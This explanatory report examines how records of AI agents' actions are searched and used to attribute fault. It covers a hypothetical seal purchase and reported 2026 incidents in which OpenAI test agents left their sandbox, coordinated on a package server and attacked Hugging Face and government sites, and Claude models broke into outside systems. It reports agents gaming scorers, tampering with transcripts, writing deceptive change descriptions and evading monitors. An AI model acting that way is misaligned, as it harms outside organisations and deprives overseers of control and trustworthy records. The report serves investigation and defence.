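Records can be false even when the agent is honest. In 1999, the British Post Office began introducing Horizon, a computer system built by the company now called Fujitsu, to keep its branches' accounts. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of the branches, and the Post Office held them responsible for missing money. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often demanded that they pay the difference. By 2015 it had prosecuted about 700 people, based largely on Horizon's records. For most of that period, English courts presumed that a computer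 was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not.

In December 2019, the High Court ruled in *Bates v Post Office*, a case brought by 555 sub-postmasters, that errors in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. The judge also found that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years. One error affected a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, in 2015. A member of staff pressed a key repeatedly while confirming a cash delivery of £8,000, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

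Hash chains with outside copies could have exposed later changes to the accounts, but they would have preserved the entries for all four deliveries just as they would a correct entry. Sub-postmasters also had little chance of proving such an error, because the Post Office controlled the records while it was claiming the money. A company that runs an AI agent can be in the same position when a customer disputes what the agent did. It should therefore give the customer access to the relevant entries and disclose known faults in the recorder. Fujitsu kept a log of Horizon's known errors, but the Post Office at first resisted disclosing it in the case.

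### Comparing records with the other party

The best way to check for a false entry is often to compare it with someone else's record of the same event. In Dalmellington, the sender had recorded one delivery and Horizon had recorded four. The company that bought the seals can compare its log with the supplier's order book and the bank's payment list.

| Company's log | Supplier's record | What may have happened |
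|---|---|---|
| One order for 400 seals | The same order | The order took place as recorded |
| One order | No order | The request was lost, the supplier deleted its entry, or the company's entry is false |
| No order | One order | The agent acted without going through the recorder, or somebody deleted the company's entry |
| 400 seals | 4,000 seals | Software changed the request on the way, or one party altered its record |

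A mismatch shows that at least one record is wrong or incomplete, but not which one. Signatures can help identify it. NIST's *Non-repudiation* covers evidence against people who deny having sent or received a message. If the supplier signs its order confirmation, it can't easily claim later that it confirmed something else. The company should request the signed confirmation at the time of the order and keep it, since the supplier may delete its own records before the seals fail.

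Agreement between the two records is strong evidence only if they are independent. If both companies rent their ordering software from the same provider, a single error can put the same false quantity in both records. The supplier's order book may also contain only what the agent sent, so it can confirm what the agent ordered but not whether the agent read the report correctly.

Many entries have no counterpart in anyone else's records. The supplier knows which seals the company ordered, but not why the agent rejected the other two offers or which page of the report it relied on. For those entries, the company depends on its own recorder.

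The supplier has records that could help explain the failures, such as the composition of each production batch, but it also has a reason to hide a change in the material. The company could ask for a signed statement of the composition with each delivery, before either side knows how the seals will perform. If a laboratory later finds that the unused seals the warehouse set aside don't match the statement, the supplier would have to explain why.

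## Finding the relevant actions in a large archive

Suppose the agents at the company that bought the pump seals record 10,000 actions a day. After eighteen months the archive holds about 5.5 million entries, and nobody could read them all to check the agents' work. But a reviewer investigating the 48 failures needs only the entries that led to the purchase of these seals. The warehouse recorded the order number on delivery. A search for that number finds the order, which leads to the session in which the agent read the three test reports. The reviewer then has perhaps a few hundred entries to read.

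This search is easy because the result and the record share an identifier. If the auditor discovers that the agent misread a temperature limit, the company will want to find other purchases based on the same mistake. No order number connects those purchases, so the company has to search for a type of mistake, which requires defining what counts as a match. AI companies carried out both kinds of search in 2026. OpenAI and Hugging Face each reconstructed a known attack from their own logs, while Anthropic looked for similar breaches that nobody had reported.

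### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment without internet access. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the prescribed way, so many agents had impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. Wijk and colleagues report that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages through an internal server that supplied them with software packages. Some got onto the internet, and about 700 took part in an attack that, between 11 and 13 July, reached parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

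OpenAI had seen warnings. According to its August technical report, an agent in a training run left a note on the package server on 12 May, asking other agents for a file. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. They recognised that the agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents brought the server down, and responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its storage and resumed the tests on 7 July.

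OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Knowing about the attack makes the June alert look more alarming than it did at the time. But hindsight bias is only part of the explanation, because the responders had found and correctly identified what the agents were doing within days. Their finding was of little use because the leaders responsible for incident response still did not grasp that the message board existed or why it mattered.

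Hugging Face detected the attack itself, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how AI agents used a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the sequence in hours instead of the usual days. The company had first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. It then used an open-weight model on its own computers, and it advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need one. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later company timeline covering about 17,600 actions.

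On 16 July, Hugging Face had a log of the attacker's actions but still did not know which model was behind them. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but had not connected them with the attack. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an alert about other activity in OpenAI's systems led its staff to files that the agents had stored with an outside service. The files contained Hugging Face passwords or similar credentials, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of OpenAI's server. The matching credentials and server name linked two archives that the companies had been searching separately.

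The two sides still disagreed about the motive. In the timeline that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face inferred from the actions that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many agents were already confident that their task had no solution. The actions are consistent with either motive, much as the seal order is consistent with either a misreading or a calculated risk.

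### How the outside investigators read 1,300 transcripts

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them 1.2 million entries from the message board. Most were file fragments, and the entries together made up more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI also gave them about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning.

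At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search tends to miss agents that used the board but did not join the attack, which makes it hard to tell how typical the attackers were. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI ran a simpler search for every ExploitGym transcript from that week that mentioned the board's location. This search returned 1,196 transcripts, including some the investigators already had.

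To test whether the new set was complete, they drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the action that had posted each one. They concluded that agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant board activity. However, most transcripts were missing small pieces, partly because resetting an agent's environment had wiped recent entries, so the set contained only a bit over 90% of what the agents had done there. The test worked because the board was a record separate from the transcripts. A company could test its own archive the same way by taking 100 orders from its suppliers' books and looking up each one in its log.

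The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, which would have taken a few bytes each to record. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them within the available time and computing power. When hundreds of agents act at once, investigators need these times to establish who learned what from whom. The investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI had retrieved exact times.

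Most transcripts were many millions of tokens long. If the average was three million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 150 hours to read one transcript and roughly a century of working time to read them all. The investigators therefore left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. This took about $400,000 worth of model time (around $300 per transcript), which OpenAI provided for free.

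These analysis agents were often unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators also had to allow for falsified tool calls in some transcripts and for the analysis agents' tendency to side with whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a misleading description, and the analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

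Even simple counts depended on how the instructions defined what to count. The share of agents interested in tampering with their transcripts was at least 20% under a narrow definition and about 50% under looser ones. The human investigators also made mistakes. Until their third visit, they believed that a recurring word in the messages referred to a project phase, but it was the name of an agent that had coordinated much of the work.

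The investigators think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but they also think they could not have done the work in six days without AI. Their analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, which were difficult to check. An auditor who uses AI this way should require every claim to cite a specific log entry. A person can then open the entry and see whether the message exists, although judging the motive behind it may still require reading much more of the transcript.

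OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. This scope excluded the events of May, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's response. The investigators could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they had no access to the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators could say whether such removals mattered, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions without a note in the text. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their decisions about wording and redaction.

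In a letter to OpenAI, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited a newspaper report that the company had dictated the terms and allowed data from only a single week. The criticism is largely fair, because although the agreed period was eighteen days, nearly all the transcripts came from the last seven. The investigation is therefore good evidence about what happened in that week, but it cannot show whether the week was unusual.

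### Anthropic's search for unreported breaches

OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began examining its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents, in which Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

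Neither of the two organisations Anthropic initially reached had noticed anything. Anthropic therefore had no victim's report to start from, and no stolen password or address to search for. It had to search for cases with internet access, which any such breach would require.

A later report by Anthropic adds a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company had relied on AI agents for the first search so that it could disclose its findings quickly, and the agents missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found this set in August while gathering material for METR. The transcript of the fourth incident was not among the original 141,006 runs, so reading those more carefully would not have uncovered it.

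Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

An archive this large needs a cheap first stage. At $300 per transcript, the approximate cost in the Hugging Face investigation, analysing 481 million transcripts would cost more than $140 billion. Most of Anthropic's transcripts were probably much shorter and needed less study, but even at a thousandth of that price, the total would be over $140 million. However, anything the first stage discards is unavailable to later stages. If a transcript had lost the part that contained the web address, even a perfect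 reviewer in the second stage would not have found the breach.

The second stage also has to be very accurate. The four incidents took place in seven runs. If Claude had wrongly flagged only one harmless transcript in a thousand, Anthropic's staff would have had to read about 9,200 false alarms to find those seven.

An AI reviewer can also be misled by a model's stated reasoning. Anthropic tested new monitors that examine a model's chain of thought on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitors missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 because the model had repeatedly stated that its environment was simulated, and the monitor treated the claim as true. A search for web addresses can't be misled this way, so it makes sense for at least one stage of the review to consider only actions, not the reasons given for them.

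Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake. In their July report, they attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, reasoning that Claude had believed it was in a simulation. After a longer analysis that included re-running parts of the transcripts, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. The quick search meant the affected organisations were warned within days, but its coverage and interpretation both needed correcting.

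### How many cases a search misses

A search's recall is the share of real cases that it finds. Finding all four known incidents doesn't show that the second scan had high recall, because a much weaker search could easily have found them too. If a search has an 80% chance of finding each case, independently of the others, it has a 0.8⁴, or 41%, chance of finding all four. If there are five cases, it has a 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, chance of missing at least one.

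| Recall | Chance of finding all of four cases | Chance of missing at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 81% | 23% |
| 80% | 41% | 67% |
| 50% | 6% | 97% |

Even if the four incidents were a random sample of all breaches, finding all four would show, with 95% confidence, only that recall was at least about 47%. To show with the same confidence that recall was at least 95%, Anthropic would have had to find 59 out of 59 known cases.

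The four incidents were not a random sample either. Anthropic knew about three of them because an earlier search had found them, so those three were probably easier to find than average. All four came from tests built by the same partner, and the designers of the second scan knew what they looked like. Even a search that finds every breach like these can miss other kinds entirely.

Reading a random sample of the discarded transcripts would help little with such rare events. If auditors read 3,000 of the roughly 472 million and found no breach, they could conclude that fewer than about one in a thousand contained one. There could still be more than 400,000 transcripts with breaches. Random sampling works better for common faults, such as misread tables in purchasing files.

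The company can also plant test cases in the archive, either altered copies of known incidents or newly written ones, and count how many the search finds. This gives a usable estimate of recall, but only for the kinds of incident the company planted.

A company can also run two searches that work in different ways and compare the results. Suppose one finds 20 cases, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second search found half of the first one's cases, so its recall is probably about 50%. If its 15 cases are about half of the total, there are about 30 cases. The two searches together found 25, so both missed about five. This estimate assumes that the second search is equally likely to find a case whether or not the first one found it. If both searches use the same language model, they are likely to miss the same cases, and the true total will be higher.

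OpenAI tested its new monitoring system on recorded activity from the attack. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI expanded the system after the attack and knew what it had to catch. A fairer test came in September, when a model in training reached the internet and the system flagged it within 15 minutes. The number of incidents the system has missed is still unknown.

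### OpenAI's wider review and the Australian portals

OpenAI is also searching 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of material for other unintended activity by its agents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to Kitson (2026) in *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars*. Storing that much data costs about $1 million a month at two cents per gigabyte, while the review costs about $15 million a month. Recording times and identifiers when the agents act could therefore save far more money later than it costs.

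A breach in Australia shows how long such a search can take. In June, OpenAI's agents gained access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government in September. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company later apologised and set up a local taskforce.

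The Medicare case involved two delays, one before OpenAI found the breach and another before it told the government. In a later case the second delay was much shorter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which relies on reporting by the Guardian, describes unauthorised access, also in June, to a New South Wales government site and to non-public data on bushfires. OpenAI found it on 29 September and informed the authorities after a 48-hour review. But the access had gone undetected for at least thirteen weeks, and a record doesn't help an organisation whose data has leaked until someone reads it.

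OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Many of these cases may be minor. In ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, a spokesperson says OpenAI is prioritising activity with severe effects on outsiders and had found nothing else as serious or as large as the Hugging Face attack. Starting with the worst cases is reasonable, but OpenAI has to guess how severe a case is before anyone has read it closely. For example, a single connection to a government website may look harmless until someone checks what the agent downloaded.

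Privacy measures can prevent a search from identifying the people affected. *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. According to *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı*, in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, OpenAI had anonymised the images before using them in training, so it could not match them to accounts or warn the users individually. A separate, sealed list linking images to accounts would have made warnings possible but weakened the anonymity.

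Other researchers found traces of the agents without access to OpenAI's archive. Fortune (2026) describes close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher, and more than 100 messages on public text-sharing sites. These finds, which resemble the results of a second, independent search, showed that the activity was more widespread than people had believed. They do not establish that OpenAI's own search missed it, since the company may have known about some of the activity without disclosing it.

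Sözcü reported that the review would take months. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices, and the complaint mentions at least 80 incidents, according to Inc. Russia. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety. The 80 incidents cannot be compared directly with the 100 notified organisations, because one incident can affect several organisations and one organisation can be affected more than once.

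### What outside investigators may see

Other agreements give outsiders more time or broader access than the six-day investigation did, though not always more freedom to publish. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a trial in which METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring. The researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers have not verified this. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI announced agreements in November with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research.

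| Investigation | Access | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board, and conversations with nine researchers | OpenAI set the dates and could redact; the investigators could say whether redactions mattered |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, over three weeks | A 61-page report for OpenAI but only a broad public summary; the investigators could not independently disclose redactions |
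| METR on Anthropic's four incidents | Transcripts from outside the incident dates; employees may share confidential information | Eight weeks at first, with an extension if both sides agree |
| Apollo Research on OpenAI's models | Selected models, training data and records of flagged behaviour | Only models and training periods agreed in advance; OpenAI may withhold material |

An investigator's right to choose what to search matters at least as much as the number of days. An investigator who receives a finished selection can check how the company interpreted those transcripts, but not whether it left out important ones. Preparing data for outsiders exposed gaps that staff at both companies had overlooked. OpenAI replaced a selection of 285 transcripts with a much fuller one, and Anthropic found its fourth incident.

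The company with the failed seals could do this with little effort by giving its outside auditor a complete list of the agents' purchases, with dates and order numbers but no contents, and letting the auditor choose which files to open. The auditor could check the list against the bank's payments for missing purchases, then look for other purchases that relied on the same temperature limit.

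## Deciding which action and which party caused the harm

Suppose the auditor opens the stored test report, finds a limit of 120 °C on page 4, and sees that the agent wrote down 150 °C. This explains why the agent ordered the seals, but the auditor still has to determine which action changed the outcome, which component or person was at fault, and who is accountable for the damage. These three questions can have different answers.

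The four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems show that more than one action and more than one party can contribute to a harm. Anthropic names a configuration error in a partner's test environment as the immediate cause, and believes the incidents would not have happened if the environment had been cut off from the internet as intended. It also faults the models for what they did once online, and its own testing for not revealing this behaviour before release. The organisations whose systems the models entered would probably turn to Anthropic first, however much the partner contributed.

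### The but-for test and its limits

An action is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The misreading passes this test. Some of the pumps run at 130 °C, so if the agent had read 120 °C, it would have rejected Supplier B, and the 48 seals would not have been in the pumps.

Many other facts pass the but-for test, including the maintenance manager's request for new seals and the purchasing policy that let the agent order without approval. The test is therefore a poor guide to fault. The agent's order is a but-for cause under all three explanations, but if the supplier forged the report convincingly, ordering the seals was a sound decision despite the bad outcome.

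The but-for test can also miss causes. Suppose the supplier switched after the order from a material that fails at 160 °C to one that fails at 130 °C, and the company's list of pumps understated the temperature of the hottest ones, which ran at 160 °C. The seals would still have failed from the heat if the supplier had used the original material, and from the weaker material if the pumps had run at the listed temperature. By the but-for test, neither mistake caused the failures, and each party could point to the other's mistake as a defence.

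Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's account of actual causation, set out in *Causes and Explanations* (2005), deals with such cases. Slightly simplified, it works as follows:

1. Write down the relevant variables and how each depends on the others. Here, a seal fails if its material is too weak for the listed temperature or if the pump runs far above that temperature.
2. Confirm that the suspected cause and the outcome both occurred.
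3. Look for a setting of the other variables in which the but-for test works. If the pumps had run at the listed 130 °C, the weak material would have failed and the original would have survived, so in this setting the material makes the difference.
4. Check that the outcome still occurs in this setting when the suspected cause is present. Otherwise, the changed setting might itself explain the difference.
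5. Remove anything from the suspected cause that the result does not depend on, such as the colour of the seals.

The same steps identify the hot pumps as a cause when the original material is held fixed. In a later version of the account, from 2015, Halpern allows step 3 to hold other variables only at their actual values. The weak material and the hot pumps then form a single joint cause. Under either version, the company would have to investigate both mistakes.

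The method is only as accurate as the dependencies in step 1. No log of the purchase can show the temperature at which each material fails, so a laboratory has to measure it.

### Log entries that separate the three explanations

For the pump seals, each explanation leads to a different but-for question, and a different entry answers it.

| Explanation | But-for question | Entry that decides it | Probably at fault |
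|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misread the report | Would it have ordered these seals if it had read the limit correctly? | The stored report, compared with the limit in the agent's rationale | Whoever built, configured or approved the agent for this task |
| The supplier forged the report | Would the agent have ordered them if it had seen the true results? | The stored report, compared with the laboratory's own copy | The supplier |
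| The supplier changed the material | Would the seals have failed if they had been made as tested? | The unused seals and batch numbers, compared with the supplier's signed statement | The supplier |

The auditor should check all three entries even if the first comparison reveals a misreading, since stopping there could miss a claim against the supplier. Suppose the agent misread the limit and the supplier also changed the material. The misreading is a but-for cause of the failure, because with a correct reading the agent would have chosen another supplier. The changed material is not a but-for cause, because the tested seals would also have failed at 130 °C. On Halpern and Pearl's account it can still be a cause, since in pumps below 120 °C the seals would have failed only with the changed material.

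### Replay as a causal test

Someone who only reads a finished transcript cannot tell whether something in an agent's history caused a failure or merely tends to appear alongside failures, because the transcript doesn't show what would have happened if that element had been different. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) therefore argues that anyone who blames a failure on something in the history should restore the agent's situation at that point, change only the suspected element, and let the agent continue.

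For example, the auditor may suspect that the agent preferred Supplier B because its offer came first in the folder. To test this, the auditor runs the same model 100 times with the stored instructions, documents and settings, then another 100 times with B's offer moved to the end. Suppose the agent picks B in 90 runs with the original order and 50 with the new one. The difference of 40 percentage points has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points, so the order of the offers clearly matters. With only ten runs for each order, a result of 9 against 5 could easily be chance.

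A model's choices vary from run to run even when nothing is altered, so the unchanged runs are as important as the altered ones. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes ReplayRCA, a method that compares each altered action with a repeat of the original action from the same restored state.

Restoring that state is harder than it looks. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested it on a benchmark in which tools fail at random, using a fixed program in place of a language model. They saved 24 states and restored each five times. The five copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state lacked the current position in the computer's sequence of random numbers, and adding it removed every difference. An auditor would have missed the differences by comparing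 the copies only with each other, or by comparing final scores, which were the same in every run.

Replay can isolate influences that are hard to see in a transcript. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment that presented the same false claim either as the model's own earlier thought or as a message from a user, a tool or its memory. Models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it was presented as a message. An agent that writes down the wrong temperature limit may likewise be slow to question its own note.

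When several steps may have contributed, changing them one at a time can miss joint causes. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026) corrects sets of steps together and accepts a set as the root cause only if the rerun succeeds. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead divides the effect between the steps using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. In the example of the weak material and the overheated pumps, whichever factor is added first raises the failure rate from zero to its full level and the other adds nothing, so averaging over both orders assigns half the responsibility to each. The tool's developer has so far validated it only on artificial examples with known causes.

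### Anthropic's re-runs of its incidents

Anthropic used replay to find out why its models had attacked real systems. Its researchers cut each transcript at a chosen point, edited the evidence the model could see, and ran the model from that point many times.

Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while repeatedly saying that it was in a simulation. If it had acted because of this belief, stronger evidence that the internet was real should have held it back. The researchers added such evidence just before the model committed to its plan. The model then said that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of runs, roughly as often as before. It abandoned its planned upload only when the data included a line stating outright that the server was on the public internet.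 Even then, in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to upload the package.

Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name was very similar to its fictional target's. The re-runs suggest a different cause in this case.

| Change to the transcript | Runs with any action against the company's site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
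| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The registration record made little difference, probably because the model had already identified the company as real. Its actions depended much more on whether it thought it had permission. A company might improve how Mythos 5 weighs evidence, while for Opus 4.7 it might first state clearly which systems are off limits.

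The position of an instruction also mattered. A reminder to attack only the named targets stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

These experiments did not reproduce the incidents exactly. In longer continuations, another Claude model invented the outside systems' replies. The transcripts already contained the model's earlier harmful actions, which may have encouraged it to continue. AI graders classified the results, and Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate.

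Anthropic applied the same logic to its own decisions. Before releasing Mythos 5, it left out some training exercises that teach a model to respect boundaries, for example by accepting that a task is impossible. It later used more of these exercises to train a branch of an unfinished version of the model. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, this branch averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now considers the omission a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. Part of the fault therefore probably lies with a training decision, which a transcript of the incident could not have shown.

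### What a rate shows about a single event

Anthropic also built a simulated security exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The rate was 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models.

In this exercise, an AI auditor staged a situation and actively tried to provoke bad behaviour, rather than replaying the incident. The 82% is therefore not the probability that the original attack would happen. In every run with severe harm, the model also correctly regarded the situation as at least partly fake. The figures are good evidence that Mythos 5 was more prone to such behaviour than its successors under the same test, but much weaker evidence of how often any of these models would behave this way in ordinary use.

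Even a faithful replay shows only how often an agent behaves a certain way, while the incident itself happened once. For example, an internal research model that had broken into another organisation's system stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. When Anthropic repeatedly restarted the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, so the original stop may have been luck rather than good judgement.

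A simple formula connects rates with a single case. Let *p*₁ be the share of runs that end in harm under the original conditions, and *p*₀ the share after one change. If the replay matches the original situation, the probability that the change would have prevented the harm that occurred is at least

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

For Opus 4.7 and the notice prohibiting access, this is (69 − 23) / 69, or about 67%. For the order of the supplier offers, it is (90 − 50) / 90, or about 44%. Both figures are minimums because the change might also cause harm that would not otherwise have occurred, which would hide part of its benefit. In many civil cases, a claimant has to show that the alleged cause more likely than not produced the harm. The 67% would meet that standard if the court accepted the replay, but the 44% would not settle the question because the true probability could still be above 50%.

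Replay also reproduces only part of the causal chain. The auditor can make the agent choose a supplier again, but cannot repeat the eighteen months of wear with the seals the agent rejected.

### How well automated attribution works

Replaying every step of a long task would take a lot of compute, so an auditor needs a shortlist of steps that may have caused the harm. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can produce such a list. They collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours identifying the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

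Zhang and colleagues call an error decisive if correcting it would turn the failure into a success, and they choose the earliest one if several qualify. This is a but-for test, which normally fails when two mistakes would each have ruined the task, because correcting either one alone would not prevent the failure. Their definition avoids this problem by assuming that the later actions also become correct, but then even a harmless early mistake could count as decisive.

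The best method for identifying the agent at fault was right in 53.5% of cases, while random choice would have averaged about 21%. A different method was best at identifying the step at fault and was right in 14.2% of cases, compared with about 12% for random choice. On the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, accuracy in identifying the step fell almost to zero.

Results on the same failures have improved considerably since then. The table shows how often three approaches found the decisive step without being given the correct answer to the task. The influence graphs come from *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

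| Approach | Automatically generated systems | Hand-built system |
|---|---|---|
| Reading step by step, GPT-4o (2025) | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Reading step by step, Claude Opus 5 (2026) | 42.4% | 25.9% |
| Influence graphs, Claude Opus 5 (2026) | 55.2% | 29.3% |

Most of the gain came from the better language model. On the hand-built system, which is closer to what a company would use, the best method still misses the decisive step in about seven cases out of ten. Finding the responsible agent is easier, with best results of 71.2% for the generated systems and 72.4% for the hand-built one.

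Logging each agent's inputs as well as its outputs can also help. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested methods for tracing the cause of a failure on 220 failures logged this way. Without re-running any of the task, their best method identified the agent responsible in 65.9% of cases and the step in 30.3%. When they withheld the inputs and the description of the system, those figures fell to 54% and 17%. Letting the method re-run parts of the task helped much less, raising the figure for the step from 30.3% to 33.3%.

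Some much higher scores are misleading. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failures whose creators inserted errors into successful runs and kept the runs that then failed. This makes the cause known, but an inserted error can be unusually easy to recognise. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-based classifier that reads each step without comparing it to the others. It found the error in 100% of runs from one system and 95% from another. GPT-4.1, which could read the whole run, found it in only 58.8% of runs from the first system.

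On another benchmark, a similar classifier found 65.7% of inserted errors but only 20% of mistakes that agents had made on their own. GPT-4.1 found 54.5% of the agents' own mistakes. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) calls attribution on Who&When Pro's single-agent runs nearly saturated. Given Xu and Gao's results, this is weak evidence that the methods would find a real misreading. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) notes that a method can score well by guessing the labelled step's usual position in a log, so it reports only the gain over such guesses.

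Sometimes there is no single correct step to blame. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that experts may reasonably disagree because they have different ideas of how the agents should have solved the task. The answer also depends on the labelling rule. Suppose the purchasing agent misreads the limit, and a second agent that checks orders approves the purchase. The purchasing agent is at fault under Zhang and colleagues' rule, because it made the earliest decisive error, but the checker is at fault under Chen and colleagues' rule, because the system could still have recovered until the checker missed the error. The company should consider both errors when deciding what to repair.

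Unreliable attributions can still be useful when counted together. For the hand-built system, all three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified the agent responsible for the most failures, even though they were often wrong about individual cases. A company could use such counts to decide which agent to improve first. Blaming a particular person or organisation requires more care. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that a named person make that decision, with the automated result stored separately as a proposal. It also points out that the fault may lie in the software around the agent.

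### When the record does not show who acted

Attribution is harder still if the log doesn't identify the agent. Nian and colleagues report a method for recovering authorship that slightly shifts each agent's word choices as it writes, according to a secret key. An auditor with the keys later moves a window along the finished text, scores each section against every key, and looks for places where the best match changes.

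In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent and recovered most of the boundaries between their contributions. It was much less accurate when the researchers removed all agent identifiers. The company must set up the method before the agents write anything. The method identifies who wrote a text, so it can't show which agent made a payment that left no text.

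Shared credentials cause a similar problem in ordinary logs. If five agents use the same password for a supplier's website, the supplier's record shows only that the company placed an order. Giving each agent its own credentials solves this. If the supplier allows only one account, the recorder, which should hold the password anyway, can note which agent requested each use.

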